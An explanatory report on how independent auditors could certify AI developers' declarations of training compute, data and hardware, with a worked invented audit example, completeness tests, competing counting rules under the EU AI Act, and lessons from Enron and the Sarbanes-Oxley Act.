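# Independent auditors certifying AI developers' training run declarations

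## What a training run declaration says and what an auditor could attest

A training run declaration is an AI developer's formal statement to an authority of how much computation it used to train a model, on which hardware, with what data and between which dates. To certify the declaration, an outside auditor would examine the developer's records and state in writing whether the declared figures are accurate, much as accountants do for company accounts and verifiers do for factories' greenhouse gas reports. Certification matters because some existing and proposed AI rules depend on figures that, for the most part, only the developer can see.

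### Training runs, and why rules depend on declared figures

A training run turns a neural network with random parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) into a working model. Software feeds the network data in batches, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

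Lawmakers tend to pick round thresholds, such as 10^26 operations. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would take a little under five months. Training at that threshold therefore requires industrial-scale hardware, which is much of the reason compute is appealing to regulate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that compute is necessary for frontier models, physically large, countable and concentrated in few hands. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

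Seeing a data centre tells an auditor little about what its chips did in the past, and the finished model doesn't reveal much either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outsider who tests public AI products learns nothing about models that a developer keeps to itself, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the results. A law with a compute threshold therefore relies on the developer's own count of the compute it used.

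A moratorium with exemptions would depend more heavily on the developer's declaration. A government might halt frontier training but let developers continue below a cap, or license one named run for medical research. Compliance would then depend on whether the run that took place was the one the government permitted, and a developer slightly over the cap would have an obvious reason to underreport. The UN board's scientists accept self-reporting as a starting point but say it cannot replace outside oversight.

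### What goes into a declaration

The EU has the nearest thing to an official template. Annex XI of its AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must draw up. A documentation form attached to the EU's code of practice, which *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises, covers some of the same information. Researchers have proposed fuller versions. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare the large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload it runs and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for a third-party auditor to check. A declaration combining these would probably contain the following.

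| Item | What the developer would state | Where the item already appears |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Operations used in training, in FLOP | *AI Act Documents* |
| Hardware and site | Type and number of chips, the data centre, its owner | Baker and colleagues; chip type also in Dean and Larsen |
| Dates | Start, end and training time | *AI Act Documents*; Dean and Larsen |
| Model size | Architecture and number of parameters | *Overview of the Code of Practice* |
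| Data | Amount, sources, and how the developer obtained and selected it | *AI Act Documents* |

These items overlap, so an auditor can check some of them against others. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to estimate compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, and suggests comparing the results to check the developer's declaration. Energy consumption could serve as another check, since chips draw more power when they work harder. Annex XI asks for this figure, but a provider who doesn't know it may base it on the compute, in which case agreement between the two numbers is not evidence that the declared compute is correct.

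Erben and colleagues propose that a developer notify the authority when it commits resources to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of a run. Because this notice is a forecast, an auditor can say only whether the plan and its assumptions look sound. The strong form of certification relies on logs and bills, which exist only once the chips have run, so it requires a second declaration afterwards.

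### No duty to certify, as of December 2026

No law known to be in force on 6 December 2026 requires an outside auditor to certify a developer's declared training compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties to document models, publish a summary of training content and, for the most powerful models, notify the Commission, but no duty to have an auditor certify the compute figure.

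American law has moved towards using auditors, but to check safety protocols and legal compliance rather than training run declarations. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to disclose their risk practices while giving government bodies the power to check. The Transparency Coalition's survey *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) adds an annual outside audit in Illinois, a Californian register of AI auditors and a study of licensing in Virginia, but mentions no certificate for compute.

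A federal audit requirement was still a proposal in September, when OpenAI endorsed it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

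### How an attestation works

Accountants have a general procedure for vouching for things other than financial statements, and it applies to compute with little change in vocabulary. It is set out in an international standard, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015). In an attestation, one party measures something and another gives a signed conclusion on the measurement. Here the developer would count its own compute, the auditor would test the count, and the authority would rely on the auditor's opinion. The fourth role is hiring the auditor, which the developer itself does in an auditee-pays model.

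The auditor first needs criteria for judging whether the declared figure is right. Good criteria let two auditors with the same logs reach about the same number, so they have to specify details such as whether work lost in a crashed run counts. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI auditing had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Criteria for compute should be easier to write than criteria for "safe", because compute is a number.

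The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence from the company's own files. For a training run, an outside record might be a power bill or a cloud provider's invoice. If the developer passes the invoice to the auditor as a file, the auditor should check whether anyone altered it or test the controls that would have prevented this. Questioning staff is never enough by itself. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, puts more weight on talking to staff. He said auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. The standard and Chiodo are probably both right, because an auditor needs engineers to explain the logs and outside records to check what the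 engineers say.

Materiality is the size of error above which the auditor must treat the declaration as misstated. Under the international standard, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of those who rely on the report. This makes a flat percentage a poor rule for compute. Suppose a legal threshold is set at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer declares 9.8 × 10^25 when the true figure is 1.01 × 10^26. The error is only about 3%, but it puts the run below the threshold. A 3% error in a run declared at 3 × 10^26 would still leave it above the threshold. Auditors also have to consider small errors together, since ten omissions of 1% each add up to 10% of the total.

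An auditor can give an opinion at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests extensively enough to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, then states, in effect, that the declaration is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a guide to auditing sustainability reports from the Kenyan accountancy body ICPAK, makes the same distinction between positive and negative conclusions. The threshold for a material error is the same at both levels.

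Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the standard, a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance is also not an acceptable reason for a developer to switch to limited assurance, the weaker form, midway through the engagement. An auditor who cannot get the logs must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or resign where the law allows it.

All of this assumes a credible auditor. Accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent enough to attest. Independence means that the auditor has no stake in the result and does not depend on the developer in a way that would discourage unwelcome findings. Accreditation can support independence, but it does not remove an auditor's financial interest in keeping the client.

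In ordinary assurance work, auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and neither standard expects them to be experts in forgery. That is workable when most clients are honest and a few are careless, but it is poorly suited to a moratorium, where the developer that matters most is the one prepared to fabricate logs.

### Accuracy and completeness

An auditor could confirm every figure in a declaration and still miss a second training run that the developer never mentioned. Financial auditors treat completeness, meaning that nothing required was left out, as a separate assertion from accuracy. An auditor can test a declaration's accuracy by tracing the declared run back to the logs and invoices behind it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a source other than the declaration, ideally a list the developer did not write, such as a supplier's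 record of every chip it delivered, and look for capacity with no declared use.

Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on this split. They ask what a verifier would have to establish before concluding that all large-scale AI computing complies with the rules, and arrive at four subgoals:

- **1.A:** the declared uses of compute are accurate, so the developer really did the training it describes;
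- **1.B:** those uses, accurately described, comply with the rules;
- **2.A:** nobody has made large undeclared uses of the declared clusters;
- **2.B:** nobody has large undeclared clusters.

Subgoal 1.A is recognisably audit work. 1.B is needed because a developer can honestly declare a run that breaks the rules, for instance by listing prohibited biological data among its sources. If the rule is a compute cap, the authority can check compliance itself once it trusts the declared figure. 2.A calls for compute accounting, which means adding up what the known chips could have done, subtracting every recorded use, and explaining the remainder. An auditor with good access could attempt that too. 2.B is harder for an auditor because a contract to examine one company's books gives no right to search for a warehouse that the books omit, and a developer can rent capacity in another country through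 someone else.

Completeness is harder to attest, even inside the known data centres, because some computing always goes unexplained. Dean and Larsen think their basic method of auditing a company's compute is too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even under serious pressure to cheat. If the same error applied to a developer whose chips could perform 5 × 10^27 operations in a year, 3 × 10^26 operations would be unexplained, enough for three hidden runs at a threshold of 10^26. The same percentage error could hide more computing at a larger developer. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly because small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise.

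A developer determined to cheat would also choose the route least likely to be detected. If a regime had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 10% chance of finding a secret cluster, it would deter that developer about as well as a 10% chance of detection. Baker and colleagues offer this as an approximation, and it ignores developers who spread small violations over several subgoals, but it suggests that even an excellent audit of declared runs adds little if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. They wrote with rival governments in mind and left open which organisations should do the verifying. Their division of the work also applies to verifying a single company under domestic law, but it doesn't show whether an audit firm could do that work.

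### Who could do the job

Private auditors, public inspectors or technical verification could check a declaration. Private auditors would be accredited firms working under contract, as accountants do. Public inspectors would be officials of a government or treaty body, with legal powers of entry. Technical verification would use evidence from equipment, such as security features in the chips or sensors attached to them, and so would rely less on what people say.

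Public and private bodies could share the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields including aviation, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. Frontier training runs seem to fit that description fairly well, but the paper did not measure which arrangements caught more violations. Baker and colleagues expect that verification by chips and sensors will be open to circumvention until substantial research has been done on it, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation.

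## Auditing one declared training run, step by step

In this invented example, a developer declares that it trained a language model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak and averaged 40% of that. The model has 4 × 10^11 parameters and learned from 1.73 × 10^13 tokens, which are words and word fragments. The developer gives the total compute as 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and asks an auditor to certify it.

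### Counting the operations twice

The European Commission gives a formula for each way of estimating compute, from the hardware and from the model, in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which PPC Land (2025) hosts in full. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, or the average share of peak speed the chips achieved. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the declared run comes to 20,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4.147 × 10^25 FLOP.

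The architecture method ignores the chips and works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. With the declared figures, 6PD is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.73 × 10^13) = 4.152 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by about 0.1%, but at two significant figures, the precision the Commission asks for, one rounds to 4.1 × 10^25 and the other to 4.2 × 10^25.

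Real estimates rarely agree so closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An auditor who sees agreement within 0.1% should ask whether the developer calculated one figure from the other.

The hardware estimate can end up relying on the declared token count without any intent to deceive. A common measure of utilisation compares the tokens a model processes per second with the most the chips could process. In the example, the model processes about 3.34 million tokens a second, at 2.4 × 10^12 operations each. This is 8 × 10^18 operations a second, or 40% of what 20,000 chips could do at peak. But putting that 40% into the hardware formula gives back 6 × P × D, so a false token count would pass both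 checks. For an independent check, the auditor needs a utilisation figure from the chips' own performance counters.

The architecture formula also assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they contain groups of parameters called experts and send each token to only a few of them. For these models, P has to be the number of active parameters. If the example model activated only 10^11 of its 4 × 10^11 parameters per token, the formula would give 1.04 × 10^25, a quarter of the declared total. A developer could therefore under-report its compute by declaring an ordinary model as sparse. To make the hardware figure match, though, it would also have to claim a utilisation of about 10%, which is below the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range for language models. The auditor can check whether the model is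 sparse by examining the structure of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

Other corrections tend to be smaller. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a detailed count was about 6% higher than the simple one. Parameters that the developer froze during training require roughly four operations per token instead of six.

Number format can matter more, because chips run about twice as fast when they store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. If the example developer had trained in 8 bits at 40% of the 8-bit peak speed but declared the 16-bit peak, the true figure would be 8.3 × 10^25. The Commission counts operations in every format equally, so the auditor has to read the training configuration before looking up the chip's peak speed.

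### Which evidence comes from outside

The auditor now has to trace each input to a document. Some are records from the developer's own systems, such as scheduler logs, which show which job ran on which chips and when. Others come from the developer's suppliers.

| Declared figure | Evidence | Is it an outside record? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip inventory; cloud invoices or suppliers' delivery records | Inventory no; invoices and delivery records yes |
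| Length of the run | Scheduler logs; cloud invoices | Logs no; invoices yes |
| Peak speed | Manufacturer's datasheet; training configuration | Datasheet yes; configuration no |
| Utilisation | Performance logs from the chips | No |
| Parameters | Checkpoints | No, though the auditor can count them directly |
| Tokens | Dataset manifests (lists of the training files); training logs | No |
| Electricity | Power bills | Yes, if another company supplies the power |

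The outside records cover chips and time. A cloud invoice for 20,000 chips over 60 days would confirm 28.8 million chip-hours, which at full speed could have produced at most 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Applying the usual utilisation range narrows this to between 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the invoices are genuine, the highest plausible total is therefore about three times the lowest, and the auditor needs the developer's own logs to narrow the range further.

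The invoice might not be independent either, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, a model developer and its cloud provider can be closely integrated or part of the same company. An invoice from a sister company is weak evidence, and a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud invoice. The auditor would then rely on the chip supplier's records and the power bill.

The electricity check starts from an assumed average draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. This figure is also invented, and a real auditor would measure it at the site. At that rate, the 20,000 chips should have drawn 28 megawatts and used about 40 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. A bill for 60 gigawatt-hours would fit 30,000 chips better than 20,000, unless other equipment shares the meter.

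Power data is better for confirming how many chips were running than how heavily they were used, because a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to its useful output. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an open research problem. An auditor can therefore use a power bill to catch missing chips, but probably not to distinguish 40% utilisation from 45%.

Erben and colleagues also suggest inferring compute from how well the finished model performs. Performance far better than the declared compute would predict is a reason to investigate, but hardly a basis for an audit opinion, because better data or training methods could also explain it.

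The same study treats a gap of more than ten times between estimates as implausible. That threshold may suit a regulator screening many models, but it is far too loose for auditing a single run, because it would let a declaration of 4.2 × 10^24 pass for a run of 4.1 × 10^25. According to the study, comparing the provider's own figures also cannot expose outright fraud, since a developer can make false figures agree. To verify the figures directly, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware. An auditor could be that third party if the contract or the law gives it access.

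### What the files show about the data

Declared data is harder to check than declared compute, which is a single number. The data might run to billions of documents, and the relevant rule may concern only a tiny fraction of them.

The auditor would start from the dataset manifest, which should give each file's source, size and hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a different one. If the auditor recalculates the hashes and they match, the files are the ones on the list. Matching hashes don't show that the training software read those files, or that it read nothing else. They also don't show when the developer wrote the list, so the developer could write a list that omits problematic files after the run. Lodging the hashes with the authority before training would prevent this. Showing that the listed files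 produced the model requires stronger methods, such as re-running part of the training or checking it cryptographically.

Token counts can help the auditor find large omissions. The auditor can convert a sample of the files into tokens, estimate the total, and compare it with the 1.73 × 10^13 tokens in the training log. The totals need not match, because developers often train on the same text more than once. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for about 10 trillion in all. If the manifest in the constructed case lists only 8.65 × 10^12 tokens, the developer may have used everything twice or left half of its data off the list. The log of the files used in each batch should show which happened.

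Sampling can test whether documents came from where the developer says, but it is much worse at showing that something is absent. Suppose the rules ban certain biological data, and the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds none. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one document in 1,000 is prohibited. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the training data contains about 17 billion of them, and one in 1,000 would still be 17 million prohibited documents. Searching the whole dataset for known titles or specialist terms would be a better use of the auditor's time, although it would miss reworded material.

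Erben and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, let alone which model wrote it. The auditor would need logs from the system that generated the text, and those are internal records too.

An auditor could reasonably attest that the files match the manifest, that the manifest accounts for the tokens in the log, and that sampled documents came from their declared sources. I would be suspicious of a certificate that the data contained nothing prohibited.

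 That would go beyond what the evidence can support.

### Looking for runs the developer did not declare

A completeness test starts from the developer's chips instead. Suppose the developer has 100,000, including the 20,000 used in the declared run. Over a year, they provide 876 million chip-hours (100,000 chips × 8,760 hours). The compute accounting for the year might look like this, again with invented figures.

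| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 28.8 | 3.3% |
| Running models for customers | 420.0 | 47.9% |
| Research and smaller training runs | 260.0 | 29.7% |
| Recorded idle time | 80.0 | 9.1% |
| Repairs and failures | 43.4 | 5.0% |
| Unexplained | 43.8 | 5.0% |

An unexplained 5% is 43.8 million chip-hours, which is 1.5 times what the declared run used and equivalent to 5,000 chips working all year. At the same speed and utilisation, those chips could perform 6.3 × 10^25 operations. A percentage tolerance, the form that materiality limits take in emissions trading, could therefore hide a larger run than the one the auditor had just certified.

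Lowering the unexplained share of chip-hours helps only up to a point. The auditor would have to get it below 3.3% to rule out a second run as large as the declared one. But a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's extra duties begin, needs only about 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 0.8% of the fleet's total, or 0.08% for a developer with a million chips. A fixed limit in chip-hours would not loosen as the fleet grew, though it would be harder to meet.

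The auditor also needs to check the hours the developer has explained. "Research and smaller training runs" takes up nine times as many chip-hours as the declared run, and the only evidence for it may be the developer's labels in the scheduler logs. Customer bills can support some of the hours spent running models, but not the developer's internal use. The auditor can't examine every job, so it makes sense to start with those that resemble large training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for sustained use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network. A developer that expected this could split a large run into smaller jobs, so the auditor should also look for jobs that pass checkpoints from one to the next.

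Baker and colleagues describe a version that relies less on labels. Physically secured computers would repeat parts of the declared work, while power meters and other sensors estimated how much computing the data centre had done in total. The declared work should add up to that estimate. This version requires new equipment at every site, so it would probably suit a treaty between rival states better than it would suit an ordinary audit.

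No ledger covers chips that the auditor doesn't know about. To find them, Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, that chip sellers disclose large sales, and that regulators keep a map of big computing clusters. They cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The example fleet of 100,000 chips would be exactly at that threshold, and a separate cluster of 20,000 chips would be well below it. An auditor can't demand a chip seller's customer list, so the authority would have to obtain it and pass it on.

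A developer might omit a run in good faith because it assumes that a model it never released falls outside the law. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume this under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a service the company provides to others. The list of models on sale is therefore a poor starting point for a completeness test.

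### Deciding which compute counts

So far the auditor has assumed that everyone agrees on what belongs in the total. They don't, and the choice can matter more than any measurement error. Besides the main run, suppose the example developer also:

- spent 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well;
- spent 0.5 × 10^25 generating private synthetic data;
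- abandoned an earlier attempt after 2.0 × 10^25;
- spent 3.0 × 10^25 training a larger "teacher" model, whose outputs the new model learned to imitate, a technique called distillation.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project. The Commission and the Joint Research Centre study count less of it. The table applies each approach to the example, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

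| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Private synthetic data | 0.50 | Left out | 0.50 |
| Abandoned attempt | Left out | Left out | 2.00 |
| Training the teacher | Left out | Left out | 3.00 |
| **Total** | **5.45** | **4.95** | **10.45** |

The highest total is more than twice the lowest, although the developer has falsified nothing. An auditor could honestly certify any of the three.

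The approaches are most similar on reinforcement learning. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues count computation that updates the model or produces training signals that depend on its current state. They use AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, to show why the signals matter. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The Commission excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models that score a model's answers, so the auditor would have to separate those jobs in the logs.

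The Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave out data that could train other models equally well, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so the example developer could apparently remove 0.5 × 10^25 from its total by publishing the dataset. Casper and colleagues identify a similar loophole for open resources in general, and suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

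The Commission disagrees more sharply with Casper and colleagues about abandoned runs. It leaves out computation that helped only through what people learned from it, which seems to exclude a failed attempt. Casper and colleagues argue that trying several versions and keeping the best is part of how developers make a model. Under the Commission's narrower rule, the auditor would need to trace which earlier checkpoints the final model was built from. If the successful run began from a checkpoint saved during the failed one, the computation used to produce that checkpoint would count.

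For a distilled model, neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the computation used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues would count the smaller amount the teacher uses to produce training data for the new model, which the table ignores. Casper and colleagues object that leaving out the teacher's training lets a developer move most of a project's computation into an exempt category. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the teacher model they had used to improve it.

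Researchers also disagree about how to treat safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, provided the developer gives an auditable justification, so that the rules don't discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, since safety training can also make a model more capable. The second approach is easier for an auditor to apply, because logs record what the chips did but contain little evidence of why.

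The broad count seems the better fit for a moratorium, where developers have the most to gain from moving work into exempt categories. A completeness test already has to account for all the chips, which reduces the extra work a broad count requires. It is difficult to decide where one project ends and another begins, and Casper and colleagues admit this will always involve some ambiguity. Their proposal for itemised reports would help. If the developer declared each activity on its own line, the auditor could certify the lines and the authority could decide which ones to add up.

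### The EU's notification rule and its 30% margin

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total before the main run starts. In the constructed case, the developer planned a run of four times the threshold, so its two weeks began when it knew the run would cross the threshold, before training started. The chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and pass 10^25 after about 14 and a half days. If the two weeks had begun only then, the developer could have notified the Commission as late as almost halfway through the run.

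The notification has to give the estimated compute and explain how the provider reached it. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement, and the provider should document its assumptions. For a declared 4.1 × 10^25, that allows anything from about 2.9 × 10^25 to 5.3 × 10^25, all of it above the threshold. Closer to the threshold, a provider could report 8.0 × 10^24, which is below it, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it, and still be within the permitted error.

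The Commission allows this margin partly because providers make their estimates before training ends. An auditor examining a finished run has logs and invoices, so a law with a hard cap could reasonably require a much more precise estimate. It could also require developers to stay under the cap even at the top of their error range. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify in stages, with more detail after training ends, which would give an auditor a final figure to test.

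The guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission says, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out how the Commission intends to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

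The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the legislation around the guidelines has also changed, with an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI applying since 27 July. The firm dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably a slip for 2025, and there is no confirmed revision of the counting rules. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and energy reporting as a lower priority. The lower priority for energy reporting is unhelpful for auditors who hoped to use official energy figures as a cross-check.

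Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models would soon exceed it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. The example model would then be below the threshold under the Commission's counting rules but above it under those of Casper and colleagues.

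## Financial statement audits, from Enron to Wirecard

Auditors of company accounts also have to check figures that come mostly from the company's own files. They have done so for more than a century, and legislators have rewritten their rules after the worst failures, two of which are closely relevant to training runs. Enron, an American energy trader, kept debts out of its accounts, while Wirecard, a German payments company, reported cash that did not exist. Concealing a training run would be closer to what Enron did.

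### How an audit of accounts produces evidence

The auditor starts by assessing risk, working out which figures could be materially wrong and who would gain if they were. A manager whose bonus depends on sales has a reason to record next year's sales early, so the auditor spends more time on December's invoices than on office supplies.

Next, the auditor tests internal controls, the company's procedures for preventing or catching errors. A common control bars the employee who approves payments from adding new suppliers. The auditor judges whether the rule would work if staff followed it, then checks payments from different months to see whether staff did follow it. If the controls work, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions.

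Those checks usually rely on samples. Suppose customers owe a company $500 million, and an error of $15 million, or 3%, would be material. One common method gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so large debts are more likely to be picked than small ones. If 3% of the dollars were fictitious, a random sample of 100 dollars would miss them all only about 5% of the time.

The same method would suit chip-hours. In the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 0.8% of the year's chip-hours. If an auditor drew 380 chip-hours at random, there would be a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. The auditor should draw them from the list of chips and the calendar rather than the job log, because the developer could have deleted the run from the log. Recognising the run would be harder, because the auditor would still depend on the developer's job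 labels.

Confirmations give auditors evidence from outside the company. The auditor asks a bank for the company's balance, or a customer for the amount it owes, and receives the reply directly. This works because the bank keeps its own records and rarely has a reason to lie. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) replaced its confirmation standard for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, as it notes in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026).

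Double-entry bookkeeping makes confirmations more powerful. A company records every transaction in at least two accounts, so if it invents a $10 million sale, it also has to record $10 million in cash or a customer's debt of that size. The auditor can then ask the bank or customer whether the cash or debt exists.

Confirmations are less effective at detecting omissions, because a bank can confirm a loan only if the auditor knows to ask that bank. Auditors who suspect unrecorded debts look for traces elsewhere, such as payments after the year end or contracts mentioned in board minutes. They may also write to suppliers to which the company says it owes nothing.

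### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms.

For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, or roughly $1 million a week in total. A partner who refused to sign the accounts would have put all of that income at risk. The fees don't prove that money swayed Andersen's judgement, but the audit fee alone was a good reason to keep the client. A ban on consulting would therefore have removed only about half of Andersen's financial dependence on Enron.

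As Enron's difficulties became public, Andersen told its employees to destroy documents under the firm's retention policy, as the US Supreme Court recounts in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, the firm knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was about to investigate and would want those documents. The law firm K&L Gates writes in *United States v. Arthur Andersen, LLP* that prosecutors alleged Andersen was protecting itself and its largest account. A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

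The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction in May 2005. K&L Gates' *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) explains that the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* notes that the Court also held that a conviction required the firm to have had a particular official proceeding in mind. The ruling did not clear Andersen's audit work, and it came too late to save the firm, which had given up its audit licences in 2002 and lost nearly all of its 28,000 American staff.

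That left the Big Four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. With so few large firms left, a regulator will hesitate to close another. There will likely be even fewer competent AI auditors, so an authority whose only serious penalty was withdrawing accreditation might rarely use it. Fines and bans on taking new clients would be easier to impose.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, requires auditors to keep their working papers, for seven years under the SEC's rules. A compute law would similarly need to require developers to keep job logs and checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the constructed model takes up about 0.8 terabytes, so storing a hundred would cost very little compared with the training run.

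The Act also bars auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial information systems. Other services need advance approval from the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors. A similar rule for training runs would be easy to write. It would bar auditors from designing a developer's compute-logging system, because they would then be checking their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI auditors disclose all financial relationships with developers and that staff wait for a set period before moving between auditors and developers. These proposals concern safety and security claims, but they would apply equally well to compute.

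Writing such rules is easier than getting firms to follow them. More than two decades after the Act, PCAOB inspectors still listed apparent breaches at EY's US firm involving financial relationships, employment relationships and non-audit services.

To keep auditors from becoming too familiar with a client, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, though the firm can keep the client. Five years is a long time in AI development, so a law could set the limit in training runs instead. A small pool of experts would make any rotation difficult, because the replacement might know less about the developer's systems than the person leaving.

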